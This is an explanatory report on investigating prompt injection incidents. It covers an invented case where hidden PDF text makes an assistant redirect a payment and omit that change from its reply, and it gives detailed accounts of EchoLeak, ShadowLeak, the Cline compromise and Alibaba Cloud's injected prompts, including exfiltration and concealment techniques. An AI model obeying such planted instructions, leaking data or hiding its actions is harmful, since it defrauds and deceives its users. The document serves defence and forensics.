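# Forensic analysis of prompt injection incidents

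## What prompt injection is and what an investigator needs to find out

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program that powers chatbots and AI assistants. The attacker writes text that the model should treat as material to work on or as an ordinary request, but the text makes the model act against the wishes of the software's operator or user. The term dates from 2022, when a successful attack usually produced an embarrassing reply. Companies have since connected models to mailboxes, customer databases and payment systems, so an attack can now make a model send money or leak files, and investigators have to reconstruct what happened.

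That work is much like investigating any other computer break-in, except that the attacker uses text, often a sentence or two of plain English, and the text works on software that is running exactly as its programmers built it.

### How instructions and data come to share one text

When a user sends a request, an AI application assembles a text for the model to continue. The text starts with standing instructions from the operator, the company that runs the application, about what the assistant is for and what it may do. The application then adds the user's request. If the request concerns a document, the application fetches it and adds its contents. The model continues the whole text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output may include a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to open a file, search a database or send a payment. The application carries out the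 call, appends the result to the same text, and runs the model again on everything so far. A model that works through repeated tool calls in this way is an agent.

After ten rounds, the text may contain the operator's instructions, the user's request, two emails and a web page in one sequence. The user sees little of it. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's commentary on a list of AI risks, lists tool descriptions, retrieved policy documents and developer instructions among the material the user doesn't see.

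Role tags are short markers that label each part of the sequence as coming from the operator, the user or a tool. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over the user's, and to use information from tool results without following instructions in them. But the tags are also text in the sequence, and the model has no separate channel for commands.

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and careless software passes them to the database to run. Programmers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data separate so that the database never runs the data as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models allow no such fix. A model only predicts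 the next token from the text so far, and at that level there is no distinction between instructions and data. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports the same view from Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role tags affect which role a model assigns to text. They trained small classifiers, called role probes, to estimate that role from the model's internal state at each token. The training data wrapped identical web text in each of the tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then took 200 real conversations, relabelled the users' words as tool output, and ran the probes again. If the tags had determined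 the role, the estimated probability that these words came from a user would have fallen to about zero. In four open models it stayed between 76% and 88%, which shows that the wording influenced the assigned role more than the tag did.

This confusion correlated with compliance. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a file to an outsider, the researchers kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. The agent complied 2% of the time when the command registered on the probes as least like user text, and 70% of the time when it registered as most like user text. The probed models were of moderate size (20 to 120 billion parameters), and it is not known whether the largest commercial models work the same way internally.

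Models do not follow every injected command. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake command in a web page, most of the models they tested followed it in 0–2% of runs, and one followed it in 26%. A reworked version of the attack succeeded in 56–70% of runs. They conclude that the models had memorised familiar attacks and were not recognising where the text came from. An investigator who finds an injected sentence in a stored record therefore can't assume it had any effect. The label "tool output" on that record shows where the text came from, but not how the model interpreted it.

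### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the attack into the system. IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* cites a definition from NIST, the US standards institute, in which a user enters a prompt that causes unintended or unauthorised actions. The victim is usually the operator, such as a shop whose chatbot reveals its confidential instructions, but can also be other customers whose data the application holds. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, getting a model to break its safety rules, and people often use the two terms loosely.

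In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in something the system will read later, such as a web page, an email or a file. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate never accesses the recruiter's system, and the attack deceives the recruiter, who is the user.

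An investigation starts in a different place depending on whether the attack was direct or indirect. The account that submitted the text belongs to the suspect in a direct attack but to the victim in an indirect one, where the attacker may have no account on the system.

### An invented case: the redirected invoice

Suppose a clerk in a building firm's accounts department asks an AI assistant to pay a supplier's invoice, which has arrived as a PDF. Somebody has added a line of white text to the white page. The clerk cannot see it, but the software that extracts the PDF's text picks it up like any other line.

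The clerk's interactions with the assistant that morning form a session, which is a continuous series of exchanges between a user and an AI system under one identifier. The session history is the stored, ordered record of the session. Here it has seven entries.

| No. | Kind of record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator's instructions | The assistant helps accounts staff to pay invoices. It may open attachments, edit supplier files and make payments of up to £20,000. |
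| 2 | User's prompt | The clerk asks the assistant to pay the attached invoice. |
| 3 | Tool call | Open the PDF. |
| 4 | Tool result | The text of the PDF: £18,400 for timber, due in 14 days, and a sentence directing any AI system that handles the invoice to replace the supplier's bank account with another. |
| 5 | Tool call and result | Change the account number on the supplier's file. Done. |
| 6 | Tool call and result | Pay £18,400 to the account on file. Done. |
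| 7 | Reply to the user | The assistant reports that it has paid the invoice. It does not mention the new account. |

Five weeks later the supplier calls to ask for its money. The investigator who then opens the history needs to find out what the system did, which text caused it, how that text got in, and whether the same attacker hit other sessions.

Records 5 and 6 show what the system did. Record 7 would not have been enough on its own, because the reply is true but omits the key fact. A firm that had stored only the visible conversation would have the request and the confirmation, with no sign that anything happened between them.

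Showing that the hidden sentence caused the change of account takes more argument. The order of events is not proof, although the sentence is the obvious candidate because it comes shortly before the change and contains an instruction to make it. The visible part of the invoice might carry a new account number, which the assistant could have copied without the hidden text. The operator might have instructed the assistant to update supplier files from the latest invoice, or the model might have made a mistake. The investigator needs to find out whether the assistant would still have changed the account if the sentence had been deleted and everything else had stayed the same.

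If it would not, the investigator still needs to find out who put the sentence there, because the history shows only that it arrived inside a PDF. The supplier may have written it. A thief with access to the supplier's mailbox may have altered a genuine invoice, or a stranger may have sent a forged one from a lookalike address. The entry point is the place where malicious text first entered the application, and it can lie outside the session under investigation. Many assistants carry notes over from one session to the next or draw on a shared store of documents, and Invicti points out that an injection written into either one affects every later session that reads from it.

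The invoice case has a version of this problem because the action in record 5 changed the supplier's file. When the clerk pays next month's invoice from a clean PDF, the money will go to the thief again, and that session's history will contain no injected text.

An investigator can't tell from a single history whether the attacker struck elsewhere. The same PDF may have gone to forty of the supplier's customers, or to three clerks in the same firm with the hidden sentence reworded each time. Failed attempts are also evidence. David C expects that attackers will have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls could reveal the early stages. If the assistant tried last month to edit a supplier file it had no permission to change, the same attacker may have been testing the method.

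### Investigation and blocking

Finding all this out afterwards is a different job from stopping the payment. A filter has to decide before the money leaves, using only what has arrived so far, and every false alarm delays a legitimate payment. An investigator already knows the outcome, can spend days on the analysis, and can compare the session with thousands of others, but depends on whatever records the operator chose to keep.

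Better filters will probably not make investigation unnecessary. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. He advises operators to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool use. According to Poireault, Fogel wants the response to go beyond prevention. Because an attack can be over in minutes or hours, Fogel proposes measures including live monitoring, automatic containment and short-lived credentials that make an agent's actions traceable.

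Investigators use some terms from ordinary security work. An indicator of compromise is an observable trace, such as a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents), a network address or a domain name, that suggests someone has breached a system. In the invoice case, the PDF's hash and the sender's domain could be indicators, though the thief can change both before the next attempt. An attack signature is a rule for recognising a family of attacks by their shared features, such as hidden text in an invoice that asks for a change of payee. A campaign is a set of attacks with a common aim, carried out by one actor or several working together.

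### How common confirmed incidents are

The public record holds relatively few prompt injection incidents. On 4 August 2026, OWASP published the third edition of its list of the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, as they had in both earlier editions. But Coker (2026) reported the next day, in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, that it would not have made the list if risks had been ranked by raw incident counts alone.

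This was the first edition to use incident data. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then used classifiers to identify 6,639 that were detailed enough to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, so prompt injection ranks first because of expert opinion. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which produces the list, says its research draws on "thousands of real-world AI security incidents". That total covers every kind of risk on the list, not just prompt injection.

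OWASP explains the gap by saying that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach a public database and "the public count understates the risk". This may well be right, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried injection yet, or if victims had failed to recognise the attacks. The way incidents are classified could also contribute to the gap. The list has a separate heading, excessive agency, for damage caused by a model having more permissions or autonomy than it needs, and someone classifying incidents could reasonably file the invoice case there.

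Some records in such databases also involve no victim, because a vulnerability database can list a flaw before anyone exploits it. For example, an indirect-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot received the identifier CVE-2025-32711 in 2025, although Microsoft knew of no customer it had harmed.

Misinformation, OWASP's term for wrong or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence a decision or an agent's action, shows the opposite pattern. Invicti notes that practitioners ranked it near the bottom in their vote, while it ranked near the top in the incident record. An investigator trying to explain a wrong payment therefore has good reason to check whether the cause was a mistake that nobody provoked before looking for an attacker.

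## Why hashes, addresses and domains seldom reveal prompt injection

Investigators of an ordinary break-in usually start by searching the records for indicators of compromise that earlier victims have reported. If the building firm ran the same search on its records from the morning of the redirected invoice, it would probably find nothing, because the attack left few traces of this kind and most of them look like routine accounts department work.

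### What makes an indicator work

An ordinary indicator, such as a file hash or domain, is useful because a computer can match it exactly without interpreting content. It also has to stay the same across attacks, be rare in harmless activity, and appear somewhere defenders already look, such as a mail gateway or a network connection log.

Malware that a criminal emails to five hundred companies meets all four conditions. One company finds the file, computes its hash and shares it. The other 499 can then search for the hash automatically, and in practice no harmless file will match. This is cheap, as Paine and colleagues (2023) stress in *Indicators of Compromise*, a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Even a small manufacturer with only basic security can use a shared list.

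They also describe a trade-off between precision and durability. A precise indicator rarely matches anything harmless, but a small change by the attacker often makes it useless. A description of how a criminal group works survives such changes better but also matches more innocent activity.

In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators by how much trouble it causes an attacker to lose the use of them. Bianco reasoned that defenders detect indicators in order to respond to them, and that an attacker who can no longer use one has to replace it. The pyramid has six levels, listed here from the bottom up.

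| Level | Example | What the attacker must do once defenders block it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash values | The hash of a malicious file | Change a single bit of the file |
| IP addresses | A server that the attack came from | Switch to another server or a proxy |
| Domain names | A website that the attacker registered | Register and host a new name, which can take a day or two to become visible everywhere |
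| Network and host artefacts | An oddly spelled browser label in web requests | Work out what gave the tool away and fix it |
| Tools | A password cracker | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Emailing staff a booby-trapped PDF | Learn a new way of working |

Bianco wrote this after the security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group that it linked to the Chinese army. Defenders discussed the report's long list of domains but paid little attention to its description of the behavior of the group's tools, which would have been much harder for the group to change.

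### The invoice case, one indicator at a time

The only unusual file in the invoice case is the PDF. Its hash would be on a shared list only if an earlier victim had found the hidden sentence and reported the identical file. That is unlikely even if the thief takes no precautions, because each invoice has its own customer, amount and number, and therefore its own hash. Hashes of the firm's software don't help either. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), a manual for security teams, lists a mismatch in a model file's hash as a sign of tampering, but nobody has tampered with the model in this case, so its hash would match.

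IP addresses show even less. The network log for that morning shows the clerk's computer connecting to the assistant, and the assistant connecting to the model provider and the payment system, as they do every day. The thief never connected to the firm. The email came from a server, but if the thief was using the supplier's real mailbox, that server belongs to the supplier's email provider and also carries the supplier's legitimate messages. Paine and colleagues warn that an address is a less precise indicator when a cloud company keeps reassigning it between customers, and less precise still when the attacker is abusing a legitimate server that is still in normal use.

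Stolen data can also leave through legitimate servers. The researchers who discovered EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Copilot, got data out through a Microsoft Teams service, so Microsoft's own servers contacted the attacker's address (McHugh, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*). A customer watching its own network would have seen traffic to Microsoft, and any record of the onward request would have been in Microsoft's logs.

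The sender's domain is more promising. If the thief registered a lookalike of the supplier's domain, the mail log contains a domain new to the firm, and a shared list may already include it. But that domain points to ordinary invoice fraud, in which a person pays a forged invoice with the wrong account number. It doesn't show that the PDF also contained text aimed at a model. If the thief used the supplier's own mailbox, the invoice came from the supplier's real domain.

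Security software also watches for malicious processes, meaning running programs that don't belong on the machine or behave strangely. In the invoice case, the usual software opened the PDF, edited the supplier's file and sent the payment. McHugh calls this capability abuse, in which injected text gets an agent to use permissions it already has. OWASP describes a similar demonstration against Operator, an OpenAI agent that browses the web. Hidden text on a web page directed the agent to fetch the user's email address and send it to an outside site, without exploiting any software bug. Process indicators become useful if the injected text makes an agent download and run a malicious program, but by then the injection has already worked.

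Investigators can usually spot a stolen login by its circumstances, such as activity on an employee's account at three in the morning from another country. In this incident, the clerk logged in from the usual desk during working hours, and the assistant used its own credentials on its usual server. The thief may have used a stolen login to take over the supplier's mailbox, but the evidence for that would be in another company's logs.

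The thief has therefore left almost no indicators of their own at the upper-middle levels of Bianco's pyramid, where blocking would start to hurt them. The tool is the firm's own assistant, and the host artefacts are those of a routine payment. Investigators are left with the technique, at the top of the pyramid, and the wording of one sentence, which ranks below even a file hash. MJ Kaufmann, an author and instructor, made a similar point in comments for ReversingLabs on the OWASP guide, saying that standard tools easily miss an attack that exists only in user inputs, model behaviour or leaked output.

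OWASP's experts write that "prompts themselves become indicators of compromise in AI incidents", and that security teams therefore have to examine the phrasing and content of inputs as well as system logs and network traffic. The security researcher Thomas Roccia calls a telltale pattern in a prompt an indicator of prompt compromise.

### How many wordings one instruction has

A sentence is much harder to match by hash than a file. If the thief can replace six words in the invoice's hidden sentence, such as "replace" and "account", without changing the request, and has five choices for each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible versions, each with a different hash. If the thief picks a version at random each time, a defender who has the hashes of a hundred versions has a 0.64% chance of recognising the next one. A seventh replaceable word would raise the total to 78,125.

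The main obstacle is predicting how the thief will vary the sentence. A computer can check 15,625 hashes almost instantly, and a defender who knew which six positions vary could write a single rule that accepts any of the five words in each. But the defender has to infer those positions from the versions that turn up, and the thief can also reorder the sentence or write it in another language. In McHugh's account, string signatures fail because many different phrasings can lead a model to take the same action.

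OWASP advises teams to hash malicious prompts in order to detect variations of them. An ordinary hash can't do this, since any variation produces an unrelated value. Fuzzy hashes, which Bianco also discusses, give similar values to similar files, so they would still link prompts that differ by a word or two. But they could mislead an investigator, because a poisoned invoice shares nearly all its text with the same supplier's genuine invoice from last month. The hashes of those two invoices would be more alike than the hashes of two poisoned invoices from different suppliers.

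*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched more than 1.2 billion web pages for injected instructions. It used phrase matching because detectors based on machine learning would have needed too much computation. To allow for rewording, the researchers collected known attack phrases and substituted alternative verbs, targets and identities, which produced 3,963 distinct phrases. That is about a quarter of the number of versions of the single invoice sentence, but a short phrase matches every longer sentence that contains it. The researchers then checked every match by hand, because phrase matching can also find harmless text, such as an article that quotes attack phrases to warn about prompt injection.

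More elaborate detectors can fail on rewording too. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes one that scored perfectly on a synthetic benchmark, then caught none of the 30 documents containing paraphrased injections in a new set of 50 business documents. Combining it with a second detector and a set of text patterns caught 22 of the 30, but the published scores imply that the combination also flagged two of the 20 harmless documents. The sample is small and machine-written, so the true rate of false alarms could be quite different, but at one in ten, a firm that receives a thousand harmless invoices a month would have a hundred false alarms to check.

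A defender could instead write a rule about meaning, such as flagging any invoice that asks for a change of bank account. Rewording would not defeat the rule if the software could reliably recognise the request. But the rule would also flag honest suppliers who change banks and announce it on their invoices. Paine and colleagues describe this trade-off, and prompt injection makes it worse because slight rewording can defeat a rule that matches exact text, while the underlying request is often ordinary business.

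Some attacks contain no readable instructions for a scanner to find. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) covers an August 2026 report on instructions that an attacker encrypted and the model decrypted. Filters that scan the input as static text did not recognise them. An investigator who later searches the stored input for suspicious sentences could miss them for the same reason.

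### Why a match does not prove that the attack worked

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so it can obey an injected instruction in one run and ignore it in the next, even if the PDF containing the instruction hasn't changed.

If the invoice attack worked 60% of the time, about as often as Ye and colleagues' reworded attack, and the same PDF reached forty of the supplier's customers with similar assistants, roughly 24 of them would have a false account number on file. All forty would hold a file with the same hash, including the 16 or so where the attack failed.

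Whether an injection succeeds also depends on the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a payment scam that the security company Zscaler found on the web, with instructions hidden in what looked like software documentation. According to OffSeq, a threat-intelligence site that summarises the findings, the scam worked on 4 of the 26 models tested. A company that finds one of these pages in its agent's browsing history knows that the agent was exposed, but it has to examine the agent's actions to learn whether the agent paid.

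McHugh discusses an injection whose text is easy to match but apparently had no effect. In June 2025 somebody uploaded malware to VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files. The malware contained an instruction telling any AI system that analysed it to report that it had found no malware. Researchers at the security company Check Point tried the instruction on several language models, and it failed. The text is good evidence that someone attempted an injection, but it doesn't show that any AI analyst was deceived.

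A hash match for ordinary malware is similarly limited, because it shows that a file arrived but not that anyone opened it. But an analyst can run the malware on an isolated machine and usually expect it to behave as it did for the victim. Replaying an injection once tells the analyst much less, so McHugh recommends recording a range of expected success rates instead of a yes or no.

### Indicators that still work

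Exact matching does catch some attackers. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten real injections that the security company found on live websites by searching for a few stock phrases, such as "If you are an LLM". These cases show that some attackers make no effort to vary their wording. But the search would have missed attackers who avoid those phrases, so the cases don't show what share of attacks a phrase list would catch.

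Paine and colleagues defend fragile indicators because an attacker may never change them, and a defender who left them out would miss an easy chance to stop the attack. They give the example of APT33, a hacking group that the security industry considers state-sponsored. The group used fairly simple techniques, and shared indicators remained effective against it.

The case for indicators is stronger at the end of an attack, where some details have to be exact. A model may act on any paraphrase of a request to change the payment account, but the money reaches the thief only if the account number is correct. Payment links, cryptocurrency wallet addresses and web addresses that receive stolen data must also be exact. These details can also be harder to replace than a sentence. A thief who loses a bank account will probably need to pass another identity check or find another accomplice to get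 a new one, so the account number would rank well above the file hash on Bianco's pyramid.

Attacks found on the web contain details of this kind. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* mentions an injection containing a fully specified PayPal transaction. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists indicators. Q-Feeds, which supplies threat data for firewalls, reproduces five websites and one payment link. The link is on the domain of Stripe, a legitimate payment company, so a defender has to match the full link. An alert for the domain alone would go off whenever anyone paid an honest business through Stripe.

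Some prompt injection attacks don't need to send anything back to the attacker, so investigators may have no receiving address to find. McHugh points out that some attackers want only to destroy data, damage a reputation, or make a security tool report that a malicious file is safe.

The attacker's own account is a good indicator in direct injection, where the attacker has to use the system to attack it. OWASP suggests an alert for more than fifty failed content checks from one IP address within ten minutes, followed by automatic suspension of the API key, the credential that gives a program access to the model. This should catch an attacker who tries one attack after another, but it would not have caught the invoice attack, which worked the first time. In other indirect attacks it could do harm, because the address and the key may belong to a victim whose assistant keeps opening a poisoned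 document.

The poisoned file is also worth keeping, even if its hash was on no list when it arrived. Paine and colleagues describe searching historical data, such as the hashes of old email attachments, for newly discovered indicators, as long as the organisation has kept the data and nobody has tampered with it. The building firm can search its mail archive for the PDF to see whether other clerks received it. It can also search its payments for the thief's account number. That search would also reveal next month's payment from the clean invoice.

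### Which stages of an attack the indicators cover

Ordinary indicators are most useful at the two ends of the attack, and after somebody has already discovered a case.

| Stage | In the invoice case | Indicators that can help |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The PDF arrives by email | The sender's domain or the file's hash, if an earlier victim has reported it |
| Reading | The hidden sentence enters the model's input | A stock phrase, if the attacker used one |
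| Action | The assistant changes the supplier's file | None of the usual ones |
| Payment or theft | £18,400 goes to the thief | The account number, payment link or receiving address, once somebody has identified it |
| Search for other victims | The firm checks its archives | The exact file, account number or address |

The first alarm in the invoice case came five weeks late. An earlier warning would have had to come from the action stage, where the program, login and permissions were all legitimate. Paine and colleagues suggest combining indicators that are weak on their own. Invoices from new senders are common, and so are changes to suppliers' bank details. It is much rarer for both to occur in the same session and be followed minutes later by a payment to the new account. The firm can look for that sequence only if it has recorded the assistant's tool calls in order.

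## Case reports: what the records of known incidents could prove

In the invoice case, the building firm itself holds the email, the session history and the payment record. In real incidents, several companies usually hold such records between them, and some of the records no longer exist by the time anyone looks for them.

Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 have fairly detailed public accounts. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak were demonstrations by security researchers, who reported each attack to the company whose product was vulnerable. The compromise of the coding tool Cline was a real attack. In the Alibaba Cloud case, a cloud company sent instructions to a customer's AI agent and later admitted it.

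### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak: two demonstrations

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and company files. Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, developed it in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' published work.

The attacker emails an employee. The message looks like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot. Nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves the email along with the company's documents. The instructions then lead Copilot to put an image in its reply and write confidential details from the documents into the image's web address. The employee's software requests the image automatically, which sends the details to whoever runs the server at that address.

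The attack had to get past a classifier that looks for injected instructions, a filter that removes outside links from replies, and a rule that allows images only from approved domains. It satisfied the domain rule by routing the request through Microsoft Teams. The employee would have seen at most a broken image, and the email included an instruction to Copilot not to mention it.

If a criminal had used this attack, the customer would have had little evidence besides the email, and not even that if someone had deleted it. Microsoft could have recorded what Copilot retrieved, its full reply, and the request Teams sent to the attacker's server. The attacker's server log would have contained the stolen details. But Reddy and Gujral note that the request could come from Microsoft's servers or from the victim's IP address, so police who seized the attacker's server might have had to work out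 whose data it was from the contents.

Microsoft's records could also have provided strong evidence of the cause. If the attacker's exact web address appeared in Copilot's reply, and nowhere in its input except the email, then Copilot almost certainly got it from the email. The records would not have identified the sender. Ordinary indicators would have added the sender's domain and the receiving address, but only after somebody had found the attack.

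The word "real-world" in Reddy and Gujral's subtitle refers to the product, which was in commercial use, not to any known victim. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes a similar attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour researching and writing a report. Radware hid instructions in an email to a user who had connected their Gmail account to Deep Research. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, Deep Research read the hidden instructions, took an employee's name and address from a different email, and opened a URL that contained them.

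In EchoLeak, the employee's own software requested the image, but in ShadowLeak, the agent's browsing tool opened the page from OpenAI's servers, so the request never crossed the customer's network, where a gateway or monitoring program might have recorded it. Enterprise defences could not see the data leave, which is why Radware calls the leak invisible to them, but the email still arrived in the customer's mailbox, and Radware advises companies to strip hidden text from emails before an agent reads them. A customer who kept the email could have shown that someone attempted an attack, but proving that it worked would have required OpenAI's records or the attacker's.

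Even OpenAI would have had to search carefully, because the agent encoded the employee's name and address before sending them. A search of outgoing requests for the name would have found nothing. Searching for the destination address would have worked better, once somebody knew it.

Radware's failed attempts show what the early stages of an attack can look like. At first the agent refused. Later it searched for the suspicious address online instead of opening it, and then it sometimes opened the address without attaching the data. Radware reports that the final version worked every time in repeated tests, but doesn't say how many tests it ran. A criminal who developed an attack this way would probably leave a series of failed attempts in the records of their own account, which OpenAI holds and victims don't see.

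Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September.

### Cline: a real attack with a gap in the evidence

Cline develops an open-source coding tool on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone can open an "issue" to report a bug. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company set up an automatic job in December 2025 in which Claude, Anthropic's model, read each new issue and could run commands on a temporary machine. Any GitHub user could therefore put text into the model's input. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the danger privately on 1 January 2026. Cline took no action until Khan published the finding on 9 February, and then removed the job within half an hour.

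By then somebody else had at least tried to use the flaw. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, describes searching GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. He found an issue from 28 January whose title contained an instruction for Claude to install a software package. The account that opened the issue closed it about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". The issue has since disappeared from GitHub, but the archive kept the original title. That title closely follows the wording of tests that Khan had run in a public copy of Cline's code, so Bargury thinks the attacker probably found the flaw by watching Khan's activity.

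Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly release jobs failed when a routine clean-up step stopped without producing any output. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, recognised this as a side effect of Cacheract, a tool Khan had written to demonstrate how an intruder can move from one GitHub job to another by tampering with files the jobs share. The job that read issues had few permissions, but the release job held the tokens that let Cline publish new versions. Khan considered the issue-reading job the most obvious way in, but was not certain that the intruder had used it.

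Early on 17 February, somebody used one of those tokens to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, a registry from which programmers install software. For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. Cline compared the files with those in the previous release and found from a matching hash that the program itself was identical. The intruder had changed only a settings file.

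These records establish that someone aimed an injection at Cline's job and that someone later published a release with a stolen token, but not that Claude followed the instructions in the issue. A log of Claude's tool calls on 28 January could settle whether it did. Khan published such a log from a test on a copy of the project, and it includes Claude's call to run the installation command. But Khan had to turn on detailed logging to get it, which suggests that the original job recorded less. Cline's post-mortem explains only what an attacker could have done, without identifying a particular issue or mentioning a log of Claude's session.

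The publisher of the release is also uncertain. Bargury attributes the January issue and the February release to the same account with high confidence, and thinks a bug hunter was behind it, partly because the added software was harmless. The evidence for the January issue is good, but Bargury presents no record connecting the account to the use of the token three weeks later. On 10 February an anonymous person, who may or may not have owned the account, emailed Khan claiming to hold working Cline credentials. Bargury prepared the report with an AI investigation tool, and the report contradicts itself on whether Bargury recovered one of the attacker's deleted scripts.

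Ordinary indicators worked well once the release was out. Users could check for it by version number, and two days later OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026) listed it in a public database of software vulnerabilities. Checking only the hash of the main program, however, would have falsely reassured users. The attacker's account name helped link the incident to another attack. Bargury found that the same account had attacked a test project of the software company New Relic the day before. That attack's technique involved no language model, so a search for similar prompts would not have connected the two.

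### Alibaba Cloud: instructions from an official service

Around the start of December 2026, a developer who posts as ZengLeiPro was using an AI agent to query Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider, through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, many of the queries began to fail. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that some of the responses included about 7,000 bytes of English text addressed to the agent. The text contained requests for the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's instructions and tools, none of which was needed for the queries.

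The developer then had to work out where the text came from. A tampered copy of the tool could have added it, or someone could have intercepted the connection. The developer repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, a digital proof of identity, and found it valid. The computer had no extra certificate that would let an interceptor pose as Alibaba Cloud. A program other than the official tool could also get the text, but only if its request included the exact string the official tool uses to identify itself. These results suggested that the text came from Alibaba Cloud's own servers, although the tests came from one machine and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

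On 2 December Alibaba Cloud confirmed this. It described the text as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would no longer send countermeasures as prompts. Whatever the motive, this was indirect injection, because the text was written to get an agent to hand over data that its user had not agreed to share.

The admission settled who had sent the text, but not what had triggered it. Alibaba Cloud blamed a high rate of requests, but the developer could get the text with a single request. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use may have left some trace, but could not confirm this. Alibaba Cloud also has not said whether any agent sent it the information. The developer's agent did not, and the developer's records can't show what other customers' agents did.

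An investigator who relied on ordinary indicators would probably have cleared this traffic, because the domain and certificate were genuine and belonged to a provider the developer had chosen. The address where the agent was supposed to send its answer would be a better indicator, because other customers could search their outgoing traffic for it.

### How the evidence divides between customer and provider

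For EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, the table lists the records that a real attack would probably have left. "Customer" means the person or company using the AI system, and "provider" means any company whose services that system ran on or called.

| Case | Entry route | Evidence held by the customer | Evidence held by the provider | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (demonstration) | An email that Copilot retrieved | The email; traffic to a Microsoft service | Copilot's input and reply; the onward request | Researchers built the attack |
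| ShadowLeak (demonstration) | An email that the agent read | The email | The agent's tool calls and the outgoing request | Researchers built the attack |
| Cline (real attack) | The title of a public GitHub issue | The source code and release history | Job logs at GitHub; publication records at npm; possibly the model's input and output at Anthropic | A researcher reported the flaw and noticed failed jobs; the intruder then published a release |
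| Alibaba Cloud (real, admitted by the sender) | An error response from an official service | The full text of the response; the results of the developer's tests | The rule that triggered the text; any information that agents sent back | The developer's queries failed |

In both email cases, the customer holds the injected text but the provider holds the record of what the model did with it, because Copilot and Deep Research run on their providers' servers. The Alibaba Cloud developer ran the command-line tool on a personal computer, so they had the whole response and could experiment with it. Cline's job ran on a machine that GitHub discards after each run, so anything the logs omitted was lost.

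In the Cline case, the injected text survived in an archive that belonged to neither the attacker nor the victim. This was possible only because the attack took place in public, since no outside archive would have kept an injection sent by email.

### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft says its standard audit service gives Microsoft 365 customers an automatic log of users' interactions with Copilot. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that this log was unreliable.

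Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes a fault in how Copilot's access to files was logged. When a user asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log should show that Copilot opened the file on the user's behalf. Korman found that the log did not show this if the reply contained no link to the file, and that a user could simply ask Copilot to leave the link out. An employee about to join a competitor could have used the fault to read confidential files without the log showing it. The fault could also occur by chance, and Korman discovered it that way while trying to generate log entries to test a new product. Bargury had reported the same fault about a year earlier.

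It is not entirely clear how much was missing. Korman describes the log as empty, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the audit events as incomplete, which would mean that the log still recorded an interaction with Copilot but not the file involved. The difference matters a lot to an investigator, because a record without a file name at least shows that a certain user was working with Copilot at a certain time, and the investigator can then ask for the conversation.

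Microsoft rated the fault "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August 2025. It told Korman it had no plans to notify customers. So a company that relied on its log from before that date may not know the log could be incomplete.

Korman's test involved no injection, because the user made the request openly. But the fault is relevant to what a customer could have learned about EchoLeak. The fault apparently existed throughout the months when Copilot was vulnerable, and the EchoLeak email contained an instruction not to mention the email. The published accounts of the fault are about files, so it is unclear whether it could also have hidden an email.

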